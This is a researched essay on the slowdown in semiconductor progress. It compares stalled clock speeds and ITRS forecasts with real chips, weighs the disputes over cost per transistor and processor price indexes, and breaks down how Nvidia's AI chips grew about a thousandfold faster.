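Twenty years after the 3.8 GHz chip, Intel's fastest desktop processor, the Core i9-14900KS, could reach 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts on some of its cores. Peak clock speed had grown about 2.5% a year. Most processors run well below that peak. Van Meter wrote in 2013 that typical clocks had stayed near 2 GHz since the mid-2000s.

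Single-thread performance, how fast one processor core completes one sequence of instructions, slowed later and more gradually. John Hennessy and David Patterson track it in their textbook *Computer Architecture* using standard test programs. The doubling times in this table are calculated from their growth rates.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
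| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Performance rose about 1,200-fold in the 17 years to 2003 and about 9-fold in the next 15. If it had kept growing at 52% a year, it would have risen more than 500-fold in those 15 years.

Performance still grew 23% a year after clock speeds stalled, because better designs let each core complete more instructions per cycle and on-chip memories got larger. These gains later shrank too, which is why experts date the break differently. *The Future of Computing Performance*, a 2011 report from the US National Academies, dated it to 2004 and predicted "a new era of modest improvement" in single-thread performance, as quoted by Hackaday. In slides for a January 2026 lecture at Stanford, Hennessy placed the flattening of ordinary processors around 2012.

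Hackaday claims that Intel's Core i7 processors showed no change in performance between 2005 and 2015. But the first Core i7 appeared only in 2008, and although clock speeds had stalled, Hennessy and Patterson's figures imply that the fastest processors became more than five times faster over those ten years.

### What the industry had forecast

The semiconductor industry was far too optimistic about clock speed, although experts who forecast the end of transistor shrinking were too pessimistic. The industry's main planning document was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States revised every two years. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002). Andrew Kahng chaired the group responsible for that edition's chapter on chip design.

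The table compares four roadmap editions with Intel desktop processors on sale in the same year. The 1999 figures come from ITRS's *2000 Update* (2000), the 2001 figures from Kahng, and the later ones from ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and *Executive Summary* (2007). All clock speeds are in gigahertz. From 2010 on, the table gives the real chip's highest short-term speed, which favours the roadmap.

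| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition | Real chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 (Pentium 4) |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 (Core 2 Extreme) |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 (Core i7-980X) |
| 2014 | 13.5 | – | – | 7.9 | 4.4 (Core i7-4790K) |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 4.2 (Core i7-6700K) |
| 2018 | – | – | 53.2 | 10.7 | 5.0 (Core i9-9900K) |
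| 2022 | – | – | – | 14.3 | 5.8 (Core i9-13900K) |

The 2003 edition's clock speed forecasts were three times too high after four years and more than ten times too high after fifteen. That edition had raised the previous edition's forecast for 2016 by 38%, about a year before clocks stalled. Recent experience probably encouraged the increase. The roadmap called for 2.1 GHz in 2001, and chipmakers were reaching it, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001).

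The roadmap's engineers foresaw part of the problem. Clock speed had been doubling every generation, and Kahng attributed a factor of about 1.4 to faster transistors and another 1.4 to pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps so that each clock cycle can be shorter. Every extra step adds a fixed delay, and Kahng put the practical minimum for a cycle at 14 to 16 times the delay of a simple logic gate. Chips were getting close to that limit, so the 2001 edition dropped the assumption that clock speed would double with each generation.

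That left the gain from faster transistors, about 17% a year. The 2003 edition has clock speed growing by 17.2% a year from 2007 to 2018, so the forecast for those years was simply the expected improvement in transistor speed. That forecast relied on voltage continuing to fall. Kahng's tables have the supply voltage dropping from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016, with the threshold voltage dropping to 0.003 volts. The permitted leakage rises a thousandfold over the same fifteen years. The roadmap marked requirements with no known solution as "red bricks", and the 2001 edition had so many that people spoke of a red brick wall.

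By 2007 the high-performance supply voltage was 1.1 volts. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so a chip at 1.1 volts uses about 2.5 times as much power as the same chip at 0.7 volts and the same clock speed. The roadmap's 2007 edition kept the 17% for transistors but cut clock growth to about 8% a year, to hold chips to 200 watts. That was still too high, and by 2013 the expected growth had fallen to 4% a year. Hennessy's slides date the end of the roadmap to about ten years ago.

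The 1999 edition also made a more cautious forecast for the speed of a signal that has to cross the whole chip, 2.0 GHz in 2005 and 3.6 GHz in 2014. A chart in Kahng's slides includes a scenario without design innovation that starts at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, which gives 4.8 GHz in 2014. Both are much closer to what happened than the main forecast, but neither is evidence that anyone predicted the stall. The cross-chip forecast grows more slowly because it is difficult to send signals across a chip, and the scenario in Kahng's slides was much too low for 2005.

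A few people warned about power. Shekhar Borkar of Intel wrote in *IEEE Micro* in 1999 that further shrinking would push power density past manageable limits, according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, an online history of computing. Others extrapolated from past growth. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran at just over 3 GHz, gave a doubling time of three years for clock speed and forecast 10 GHz within five years. At that rate, a 3 GHz chip would reach about 9.5 GHz in five years.

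The roadmap was presented as a forecast, though it can also be read as a set of targets. The foreword of ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) says it "predicts the main trends" for fifteen years ahead. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions, and equipment suppliers do need to know what chipmakers want even if nobody yet knows how to build it. In July 2005, after Intel had given up on 4 GHz, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments described the new edition as "significantly more aggressive" on several scaling parameters, as *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reported. He didn't name clock speed, but according to the 2007 edition, the 2005 one still had clocks growing at the full 17% a year until 2022. Whether these numbers were targets or predictions, anyone who planned around them would have expected chips several times faster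 than the ones they got.

### Computation per unit of energy

The arithmetic of Dennard scaling also gives the rate at which computing per joule should improve. If the voltage falls by 30% per generation, the energy of each switch falls 2.8-fold, and with two-year generations the number of switches per joule doubles every 1.3 years. If the voltage falls by 15%, the doubling takes about 2.1 years. If the voltage stays fixed, only the capacitance shrinks, and the doubling takes four years.

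Measurements show a slowdown of about this kind. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and his colleagues estimated in 2011 that computations per kilowatt-hour at full load had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. The trend began decades before the microprocessor, so Dennard scaling cannot explain all of it. For the years after 2000, Koomey later found a doubling time of a little over two and a half years. Sun and colleagues found that the FLOP/s per watt of graphics chips doubled every three to four years in their data from 2000 to 2019. Over ten years, efficiency grows about 76-fold with a doubling time of 1.6 years, 14-fold with 2.6 years, and 7-fold with 3.5 years.

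Koomey's series and the graphics-chip series cover different machines, so the increase from 2.6 to 3.5 years may not be a further slowdown. Both show slower growth than the long-run trend, but well above the near-zero growth that clock speed might suggest.

Sun and colleagues also report that graphics chips used between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre at most process nodes, and they conclude that Dennard scaling generally held until the newest ones. Constant power density is weak evidence for this, because Dennard scaling also requires clock speeds to rise by 41% every generation. In their data, graphics-chip clocks tripled from about 0.6 to 1.8 GHz, which would have taken about three generations under Dennard scaling. Designers also choose clock speeds to suit the available cooling, so power density can stay flat long after Dennard scaling has failed.

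Some of the remaining gains come from reducing the energy used for steps other than arithmetic. According to Hennessy's slides, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching and managing a single instruction in a modern processor core takes 20 to 40, and reading data from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 or more. A chip that does many multiplications per instruction spreads the instruction overhead across them, which is one reason parallel and specialised chips became the industry's main response.

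Heat stalled clock speeds near 2 GHz, as Van Meter says, but the problem came from leakage and the supply voltage, not from Landauer's limit, which he cites in his explanation. Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. By Hennessy's figures, adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 0.03 picojoules, or ten million times that minimum. Even if the adder erased a hundred bits, it would use 100,000 times the minimum for erasing them.

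### Dark silicon

When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, a 2011 paper by Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and four co-authors, argued that power would soon limit this approach too. If density keeps rising and voltage hardly falls, a chip contains more transistors than it can switch at once within its power limit, and the part that has to stay off is called "dark silicon". In the fixed-voltage example above, a chip that keeps its 3 GHz clock and its original power can use only half of its transistors after two generations.

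Their forecast combined three models. The first projected how transistors would improve, using either the ITRS figures or a more conservative set. The second used data on existing processors to estimate how much power and area a core needs for a given speed. The third estimated how much a set of parallel programs would gain from more cores, given that extra cores don't speed up the parts that run one step at a time. The forecast kept chip area and power fixed throughout, with power at 125 watts.

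"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" concluded that 21% of a chip would have to stay dark, or powered off, at the 22 nm node and more than half at 8 nm. Under the ITRS projections, the average program would run 7.9 times faster by 2024 than on the 45 nm chips used as the baseline. Under more conservative projections, it would run only 3.7 times faster. Doubling performance in each of the five generations would have made it 32 times faster. The paper calls the difference between 32 and 7.9 a 24-fold gap, but as a ratio the forecast falls short by a factor of four.

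Today's processors support the premise about power. Sun and colleagues note that chips can stay within their rated power by shutting down parts of their circuits. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server processor from 2024, has 192 cores that can each reach 3.7 GHz, but AMD guarantees only 2.25 GHz when all of them are working. Engineers sometimes call this "dim" silicon, because all the cores are on but run below their top speed.

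The speed forecast is harder to check and can only be tested against a rough estimate. Desktop processors at 45 nm typically had four cores, and AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X of 2024 has sixteen. If each new core is two to three times as fast as a 45 nm core, a program that used every core perfectly would run 8 to 12 times faster. Real programs would gain less, which puts the result close to the optimistic forecast of 7.9 times and well short of 32. The newer chip also has a higher power rating, 170 watts. The assumption of a fixed power budget failed completely in servers, where the EPYC 9965 is rated at 500 watts and buyers who could cool such chips got more cores than forecast.

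The dark share is hard to measure because designers fill that silicon with on-chip memory, which switches rarely, and with circuits for particular tasks that stay off most of the time. The forecast also covered general-purpose cores running ordinary parallel programs and left out chips without general-purpose cores, which AI developers went on to buy.

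## Cost per transistor: whether it has stopped falling

After clock speeds stalled, chipmakers kept adding cores because each new node still made transistors cheaper. Since about 2012, engineers and chip buyers have disagreed about whether new nodes still do that. Higher density doesn't guarantee cheaper transistors, because a wafer made on a newer node also costs more.

### Working out the cost of a transistor

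The basic calculation is

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (chips per wafer × yield × transistors per chip)

The number of transistors on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area times its transistor density. If wafer size and yield stay the same at a new node, the cost per transistor therefore falls only if density rises by a larger percentage than the wafer price.

The cost of a transistor fell for decades. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020), each new node roughly halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly. Cost per transistor fell about 21% a year when new nodes arrived every three years, and almost 30% a year once they began arriving every two years in the mid-1990s. Manufacturers periodically offset the rise in processing costs by moving to larger wafers, most recently to 300 mm in about 2002. Intel expected 450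 mm wafers at the 22 nm node, but the industry never adopted them.

The cost per transistor at TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm nodes can be estimated from press reports of wafer prices, which TSMC doesn't publish. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and about $30,000 for a 2 nm one. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* gives only $22,000 to $24,000 for 2 nm. The 2 nm node fits about 15% more transistors into the same area, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. The table applies these figures to an imaginary chip of 100 square millimetres, assuming 20 billion transistors at 3 nm and a yield of 80% at both nodes.

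| | 3 nm | 2 nm, low price | 2 nm, middle price | 2 nm, high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $20,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| Chips per wafer | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Working chips | 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Transistors per chip | 20 billion | 23 billion | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| Cost per billion transistors | $1.95 | $1.87 | $2.04 | $2.55 |
| Change from 3 nm | – | −4% | +4% | +30% |

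The 2 nm node breaks even with 3 nm on cost per transistor at a wafer price of $23,000, which is 15% more than the $20,000 price of a 3 nm wafer. At $30,000, it would need 50% more density than 3 nm to break even. If its yield were also 70% while the 3 nm yield stayed at 80%, it would need 71% more (1.5 × 80/70 = 1.71).

### The claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nm

The complaints came from "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay manufacturers called foundries to make them. Flamm names Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among those that said publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node, so their graphics chips went from 28 nm in 2011 to 16 and 14 nm in 2016. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising.

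In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm. Milind Shah of Google made the same claim in a short course at the International Electron Devices Meeting in 2023. Or-Bach quotes him in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest as saying that cost scaling, which used to make a transistor 30% cheaper with each generation, "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reported that Shah had shown an increase since 2012, but in the quoted sentence he says only that the cost stayed flat. If it stayed flat in dollars from 2012 to 2023, it fell by about a quarter after US inflation. Or-Bach has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company promotes stacking transistors as an alternative to shrinking them.

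Intel was the main company to say that cost per transistor was still falling. At its 2015 investor meeting, it showed the cost of processing a given area of silicon rising 29% from 22 nm to 14 nm, while the area per transistor shrank by more than half, so the cost per transistor fell 38%. Three years earlier, Intel had shown investors a chart with a different cost history. Flamm digitised both charts and set the cost at the 90 nm node to 100.

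| Node | Year | Intel's 2012 chart | Intel's 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 100 | 100 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 49 | 71 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 28 | 50 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 18 | 36 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 11 | 26 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | – | 16 |

From 90 to 22 nm, cost per transistor fell about 23% a year on the 2012 chart and 15% a year on the 2015 one. The older chart shows the decline slowing after 45 nm, while the newer one shows it speeding up at 14 nm. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of density from one based on transistor counts on real chips to a theoretical figure that leaves out the extra space real chips need for wiring.

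Intel's 2015 chart also forecast that a transistor at 10 nm would cost 41% less than at 14 nm. The 10 nm node arrived in late 2019, two years late, so even if the forecast was right, the delay cut the yearly decline to 9.7%. Flamm gives 21% a year for the original schedule, but the dates in his table imply 15%. According to Flamm, Intel stopped publishing such claims after September 2017.

TSMC has justified its price increases by the cost of building factories, according to Sims in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*.

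### Which costs each side counts

Intel and the fabless companies could both have been right, because they were counting different costs. Intel reported its own processing costs, probably without research and development. A fabless company pays the foundry's price, which includes the foundry's profit, and also pays to design the chip and make the masks, the plates that carry the chip's pattern.

The costs of design and masks hardly depend on how many chips a company makes. Flamm cites estimates of about $270 million to design an advanced chip at the 16/14 nm node, up from $170 million at 32/28 nm, and $10 million to $18 million for a set of 14 nm masks. The total of about $284 million, spread over 5,000 wafers, adds about $57,000 to the cost of each, compared with roughly $6,000 to $10,000 to process a 14 nm wafer. Over 500,000 wafers, it adds less than $600 each. Intel sold hundreds of millions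 of processors a year, so its costs were much closer to those at the higher volume. For a small company, the older node could easily be cheaper per working transistor, even though its wafers held fewer of them.

Many companies did stay on older nodes. When the foundry GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018, its chief executive said most of its customers had no plans to use one.

Cost per transistor also depends on the age of the process. Yields are usually low when production starts and improve with experience. If a new node yields 60% and an old one yields 90%, that difference alone makes each new transistor 1.5 times as expensive. The old factory's equipment may also be paid off. A new node therefore looks worse in a comparison made at its launch than in one made a few years later.

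A rough comparison of two Nvidia chips suggests that the silicon cost of a transistor fell by about 36% between 2012 and 2022, or 4% a year. Nvidia's largest 28 nm chip of 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors on 561 square millimetres. Its H100 of 2022, made on a process of the 5 nm generation, had 80 billion on 814, which is 7.8 times the density. TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000 each 2nm wafer* gives a price of about $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014 and implies about $15,000 for a 4 or 5 nm wafer, or about five times as much. An unofficial compilation by Live in the Future has the cost per transistor falling about 9% a year from 28 nm to 3 nm, then rising 22% at 2 nm. It uses the highest density each process can reach and assumes that every chip works, so it probably makes the newer nodes look cheaper than they are.

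Neither estimate includes design costs, which could cancel out a 4% gain for many buyers. But for silicon alone, the claim that cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm is too strong, although the 20 to 30% yearly decline did end.

### Did processor prices really stop falling?

Economists have mostly studied prices, because chipmakers rarely publish their costs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that most of this slowdown was a measurement error.

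The official index appears to follow the price of each model from one period to the next, which works only if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive. Intel cut list prices within a year for every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but for only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. If a $300 chip stays at $300 while a new one, 40% faster, also goes on sale at $300, the index shows no decline, although buyers can now get more performance for the same money.

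Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index instead, which estimates how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(performance score) + *d* × *D*

where *D* is 0 for the first year and 1 for the second. The coefficient *d* measures how much the price changed for a chip of the same quality, and the percentage change is e^*d* − 1. For 2010 to 2011 *d* was −1.027, a 64% fall. The scores came from SPEC, a standard set of test programs. They used only prices from each chip's first year on sale, because they suspected that the list prices of older chips no longer matched what large buyers paid.

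They also ran a version that replaced the scores with technical features such as clock speed, cores and memory. The table gives the average yearly price change.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Test scores, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Test scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

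The result depends mainly on how the economist measures quality. Flamm measured it by technical features and used every list price he could collect for Intel desktop processors. His price index fell about 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, but only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

Byrne and colleagues object that an index based on features mostly tracks clock speed. The one they built showed no improvement in chips between 2010 and 2013, although test scores rose. Flamm answers that features belong in the equation because they affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. He simulated a market in which the true price fall was $10, and an equation that controlled only for speed gave an estimate of $75. He also cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, which began with first-year prices and test scores, as Byrne and colleagues did, and found much smaller price declines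 after adding technical features.

The two sides also disagree about hidden discounts. Flamm compared Intel's list prices with online retail prices for 163 processors and found that the relationship between them did not change after 2006. Byrne and colleagues reply that retail prices are what small buyers pay, so they can't be used to detect discounts to computer makers.

The 42% figure is probably too high as a measure of progress. Almost half of the total decline from 2009 to 2013, in logarithmic terms, came between 2010 and 2011, and the estimate for the final year is only 22%. Their equations also imply that a chip that was 10% faster cost about 28% more, so the price of a chip of fixed speed fell much faster than the price of a unit of performance. Two of their other numbers give a simpler estimate. List prices of new chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance on tests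 that use all the cores rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, which together imply that the price of performance fell 31% a year (0.89/1.29 = 0.69). Either way, the official 6% looks much too low. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that it was still a puzzle why the prices of whole computers had not fallen nearly as fast.

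None of these indexes measures the cost of a transistor, because they track prices, which include profit. Flamm shows that Intel set out to raise its margins after 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned in 2006 against inferring the pace of technological progress from chip prices, even over fairly long periods.

Memory chip prices provide a check that doesn't depend on Intel. A Korean index of export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2% a year until 2016. Prices of flash memory, which stores data without power, kept falling, but at about half their earlier rate. This supports Flamm's view that costs were falling more slowly, but it isn't conclusive, because by 2011 three companies sold 80 to 90% of all DRAM and may have been able to charge more.

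### Factory costs

An older prediction held that the rising cost of factories and equipment would stop chip prices from falling. In January 1996, Scientific American ran the cover line "Microchip progress: end in sight?" for an article by the industry analysts Jerry D. Hutcheson and his son G. Dan Hutcheson. Pountain (1996), in *Idealog 18*, summarised their argument as being that shrinking might reach a limit, and that chips might then stop getting cheaper. In the more cautious words of the subtitle of Hutcheson and Hutcheson (1996), *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry*, the days of runaway growth "may be numbered".

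The prediction was poorly timed. By Intel's 2012 figures, the cost of a transistor fell 17% a year between the 350 nm and 250 nm nodes (1995 to 1997) and 32% a year between 180 nm and 130 nm (1999 to 2001). The younger Hutcheson later became an optimist, arguing in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* (2006) that the cost of a transistor falls almost in proportion as the number on a chip grows, and that the barriers people then feared probably wouldn't matter.

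Factories have become very expensive, but their cost is spread over millions of wafers. TechSpot reports that the consulting firm IBS estimated the cost of a 2 nm factory making 50,000 wafers a month at about $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3 nm one. Over five years of full production, the factory would make 3 million wafers, so the extra $8 billion would add about $2,700 to each. That is only about a quarter of the reported $10,000 difference in price between 2 nm and 3 nm wafers. The rest would have to come from other production costs, research and TSMC's profit.

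Factory costs had a clearer effect on the number of manufacturers. Intel predicted in 2012 that by 2016 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC would sell enough chips to justify building factories for the most advanced logic. After GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, only those three were still developing processes below 10 nm.

### Wafer prices for the newest nodes

Many of the 2025 reports of $30,000 wafers trace back to Taiwanese newspapers, so they don't independently confirm each other. The same newspapers mentioned a price of up to $45,000 for a later node. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) gives that price for the 1.4 nm node, A14, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gives it for A16. Imec's planned dimensions imply that A14 would be about 20% denser than N2, so if the $45,000 price is for A14, a transistor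 would cost about 25% more than on N2.

Prices at existing nodes may be rising as well. Design & Reuse reported that prices for TSMC's nodes below 5 nm would rise 5 to 10% from 2026. If density and yield stay the same, the cost of a transistor rises by the same percentage. This reverses the older pattern. According to a study that Flamm cites, foundry prices for wafers of the same quality fell every year, by 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010.

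SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper*, which covered the 2025 International Electron Devices Meeting, said that improvements in chip cost and power use had "slowed to a crawl". Customers still book the new nodes because their transistors are faster and use less power, which can be worth more to a phone maker or a data centre than cheaper transistors. Or-Bach similarly argues that shrinking continues because it benefits the whole system, since fitting more components closer together improves performance even if each transistor costs the same.

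## How AI chips kept getting faster

AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs) and other chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and developers use them to train and run AI models. Chipmakers can no longer count on a new process node for much faster or much cheaper transistors, but Nvidia still rates its leading AI chip of 2022 at about a thousand times the speed of its 2012 counterpart. That figure compares 32-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the new one. With 32-bit arithmetic on both, the gain was about 17-fold.

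### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

In a neural network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications, which can all run at the same time because the neurons in a layer don't depend on each other's results. A chip with one multiplier needs a million clock cycles, while a chip with 1,000 multipliers needs 1,000 cycles. The layers have to run one after another, but each contains so much parallel work that this hardly limits the speed.

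Designers can speed up a neural network by adding multipliers to a chip, even if its clock speed stays the same. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research institute Epoch AI, covers 47 AI chips released from 2010 to 2023. Their clock speeds showed no significant trend, but their 32-bit FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years.

Extra multipliers don't save energy, though, and AI chips have to get rid of their heat like any others. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally said that parallelism improves performance but not efficiency. Efficiency gains come mainly from shorter number formats and from spreading the energy overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic.

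### Nvidia's account of its thousandfold gain

Dally's chart runs from Nvidia's K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100 of 2022, at 4,000 trillion. He divided the gain into four factors. A year later, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), he extended the comparison to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and added a fifth factor. The last column gives each factor's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

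| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share, K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Twice the silicon | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

Shorter formats help because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, according to Dally (reported in StatNano, 2023). Energy figures from the engineer Mark Horowitz, which Dally used in his 2023 talk, fit this rule well. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. By Dally's figures, the 8-bit circuit is also 12 times smaller. Researchers had found that many neural networks are just as accurate with less precise numbers,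 so Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic in the P100 of 2016 and later 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

The second factor comes mainly from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices (tables of numbers) in one step. Nvidia introduced them in 2017 with the V100. On Nvidia's chips, fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules. If the instruction does a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, fetching accounts for 95% of the energy. If it multiplies whole matrices, the arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and fetching's share falls to 21%, or 16% for the 8-bit version.

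Sparsity means skipping weights that are zero. Developers can often set many of a trained network's weights to zero without losing accuracy. Nvidia's chips since the A100 of 2020 can skip two out of every four weights, which doubles their peak speed, but only for networks that developers have prepared in this way.

The total gain is easier to check than each cause's share of it, which can depend on how it is measured. The Next Platform divided the same thousandfold gain into factors of 2.5 for smaller transistors and faster clocks, 4 for lower precision and 100 for architecture. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers is a fourfold gain when measured by the number of bits, but a sixteenfold gain when measured by the multiplier's energy use.

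The chips' rated speeds allow a third split. The H100's ordinary 32-bit speed is 17 times that of the K20X. On the H100 itself, 8-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores is about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and sparsity doubles that. Multiplying 17 by 30 by 2 gives 1,020. The 17 breaks down further into the factors of chip performance:

7.8 (density) × 1.45 (chip area) × 2.7 (clock speed) × 0.56 (operations per transistor per cycle) = 17

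Clock speed rose from 0.73 GHz to a peak of about 2 GHz, and rated power rose from 235 to 700 watts. The last factor is below 1 because tensor cores and on-chip memory take up part of the H100 but add nothing to its ordinary 32-bit speed.

Counted this way, ordinary hardware progress accounted for about 41% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with the 13% for smaller transistors in Dally's first list. Dally says that speed rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold by 2024, so power must have risen about fourfold, but neither of his lists has an entry for power. Some of that increase is presumably included in his other factors. The common conclusion that smaller transistors contributed very little is therefore doubtful. Without the 7.8-fold rise in density, Nvidia could not have fitted most of the tensor cores onto the chip.

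### Speed at a fixed number format

Epoch AI measures each number format separately to avoid mixing them. Performance in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 2.6 years, and performance across almost 2,000 other graphics chips improved at nearly the same rate. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) reports growth of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic.

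The 16-bit rate is less certain than the 32-bit one. In 2025, The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quoted a version of the same figure as 32%. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it gave about 20% a year for raw operations per second, a doubling every 3.8 years. Epoch AI's current data also list the same speed for the B200 with and without tensor cores, which may push up the measured 16-bit growth.

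Switching to lower-precision number formats gave a large gain on top of this trend. On average, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores ran about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, 8-bit about 13 times and 4-bit about 18 times. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the fixed-format rate.

Nvidia's headline figures include the change of number format between the first and last chip and the doubling from sparsity, both of which Epoch AI's trend leaves out. Both sets of figures use peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. Epoch AI estimates that training runs typically achieve 20 to 70% of the peak. Peak speeds also don't reflect software improvements. The H100's 16-bit peak is only 3.2 times the A100's, but Dally reported that in standard training tests it was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been two and a half years earlier.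 Over the same period, better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster.

The next table compares the K20X, released in November 2012, with the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 module, which Epoch AI dates to June 2024. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Format on the Blackwell chip (K20X always 32-bit) | K20X | Blackwell | Ratio | Doubling time | Gain per five years |
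|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.94 | 90 | 23 | 2.6 years | 3.9 times |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 3.94 | 2,500 | 630 | 1.2 years | 16 times |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 3.94 | 5,000 | 1,270 | 1.1 years | 22 times |
| 4-bit, tensor cores | 3.94 | 10,000 | 2,540 | 1.0 years | 30 times |
| 4-bit with sparsity | 3.94 | 20,000 | 5,080 | 0.9 years | 40 times |

Dally's slide lists Blackwell speeds of 10,000 for 8-bit and 20,000 for 4-bit arithmetic without mentioning sparsity. Each is twice what the 16-bit speed implies, so the table halves them for the rows without sparsity. The Blackwell chip is 23 times as fast as the K20X when both use the same number format. When each chip uses its fastest format, Blackwell is 2,540 times as fast, or 5,080 times if half of the weights are zero.

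### Testing Huang's law

At Nvidia's 2018 developer conference, Jensen Huang said that the company's GPUs had made molecular dynamics simulations 25 times faster in five years, while Moore's law would have made them ten times faster. He called this "a new law", and journalists named it Huang's law. A 25-fold gain in five years is 90% a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Huang's tenfold figure for Moore's law assumes a doubling every 18 months, and a doubling every two years would give a factor of 5.7.

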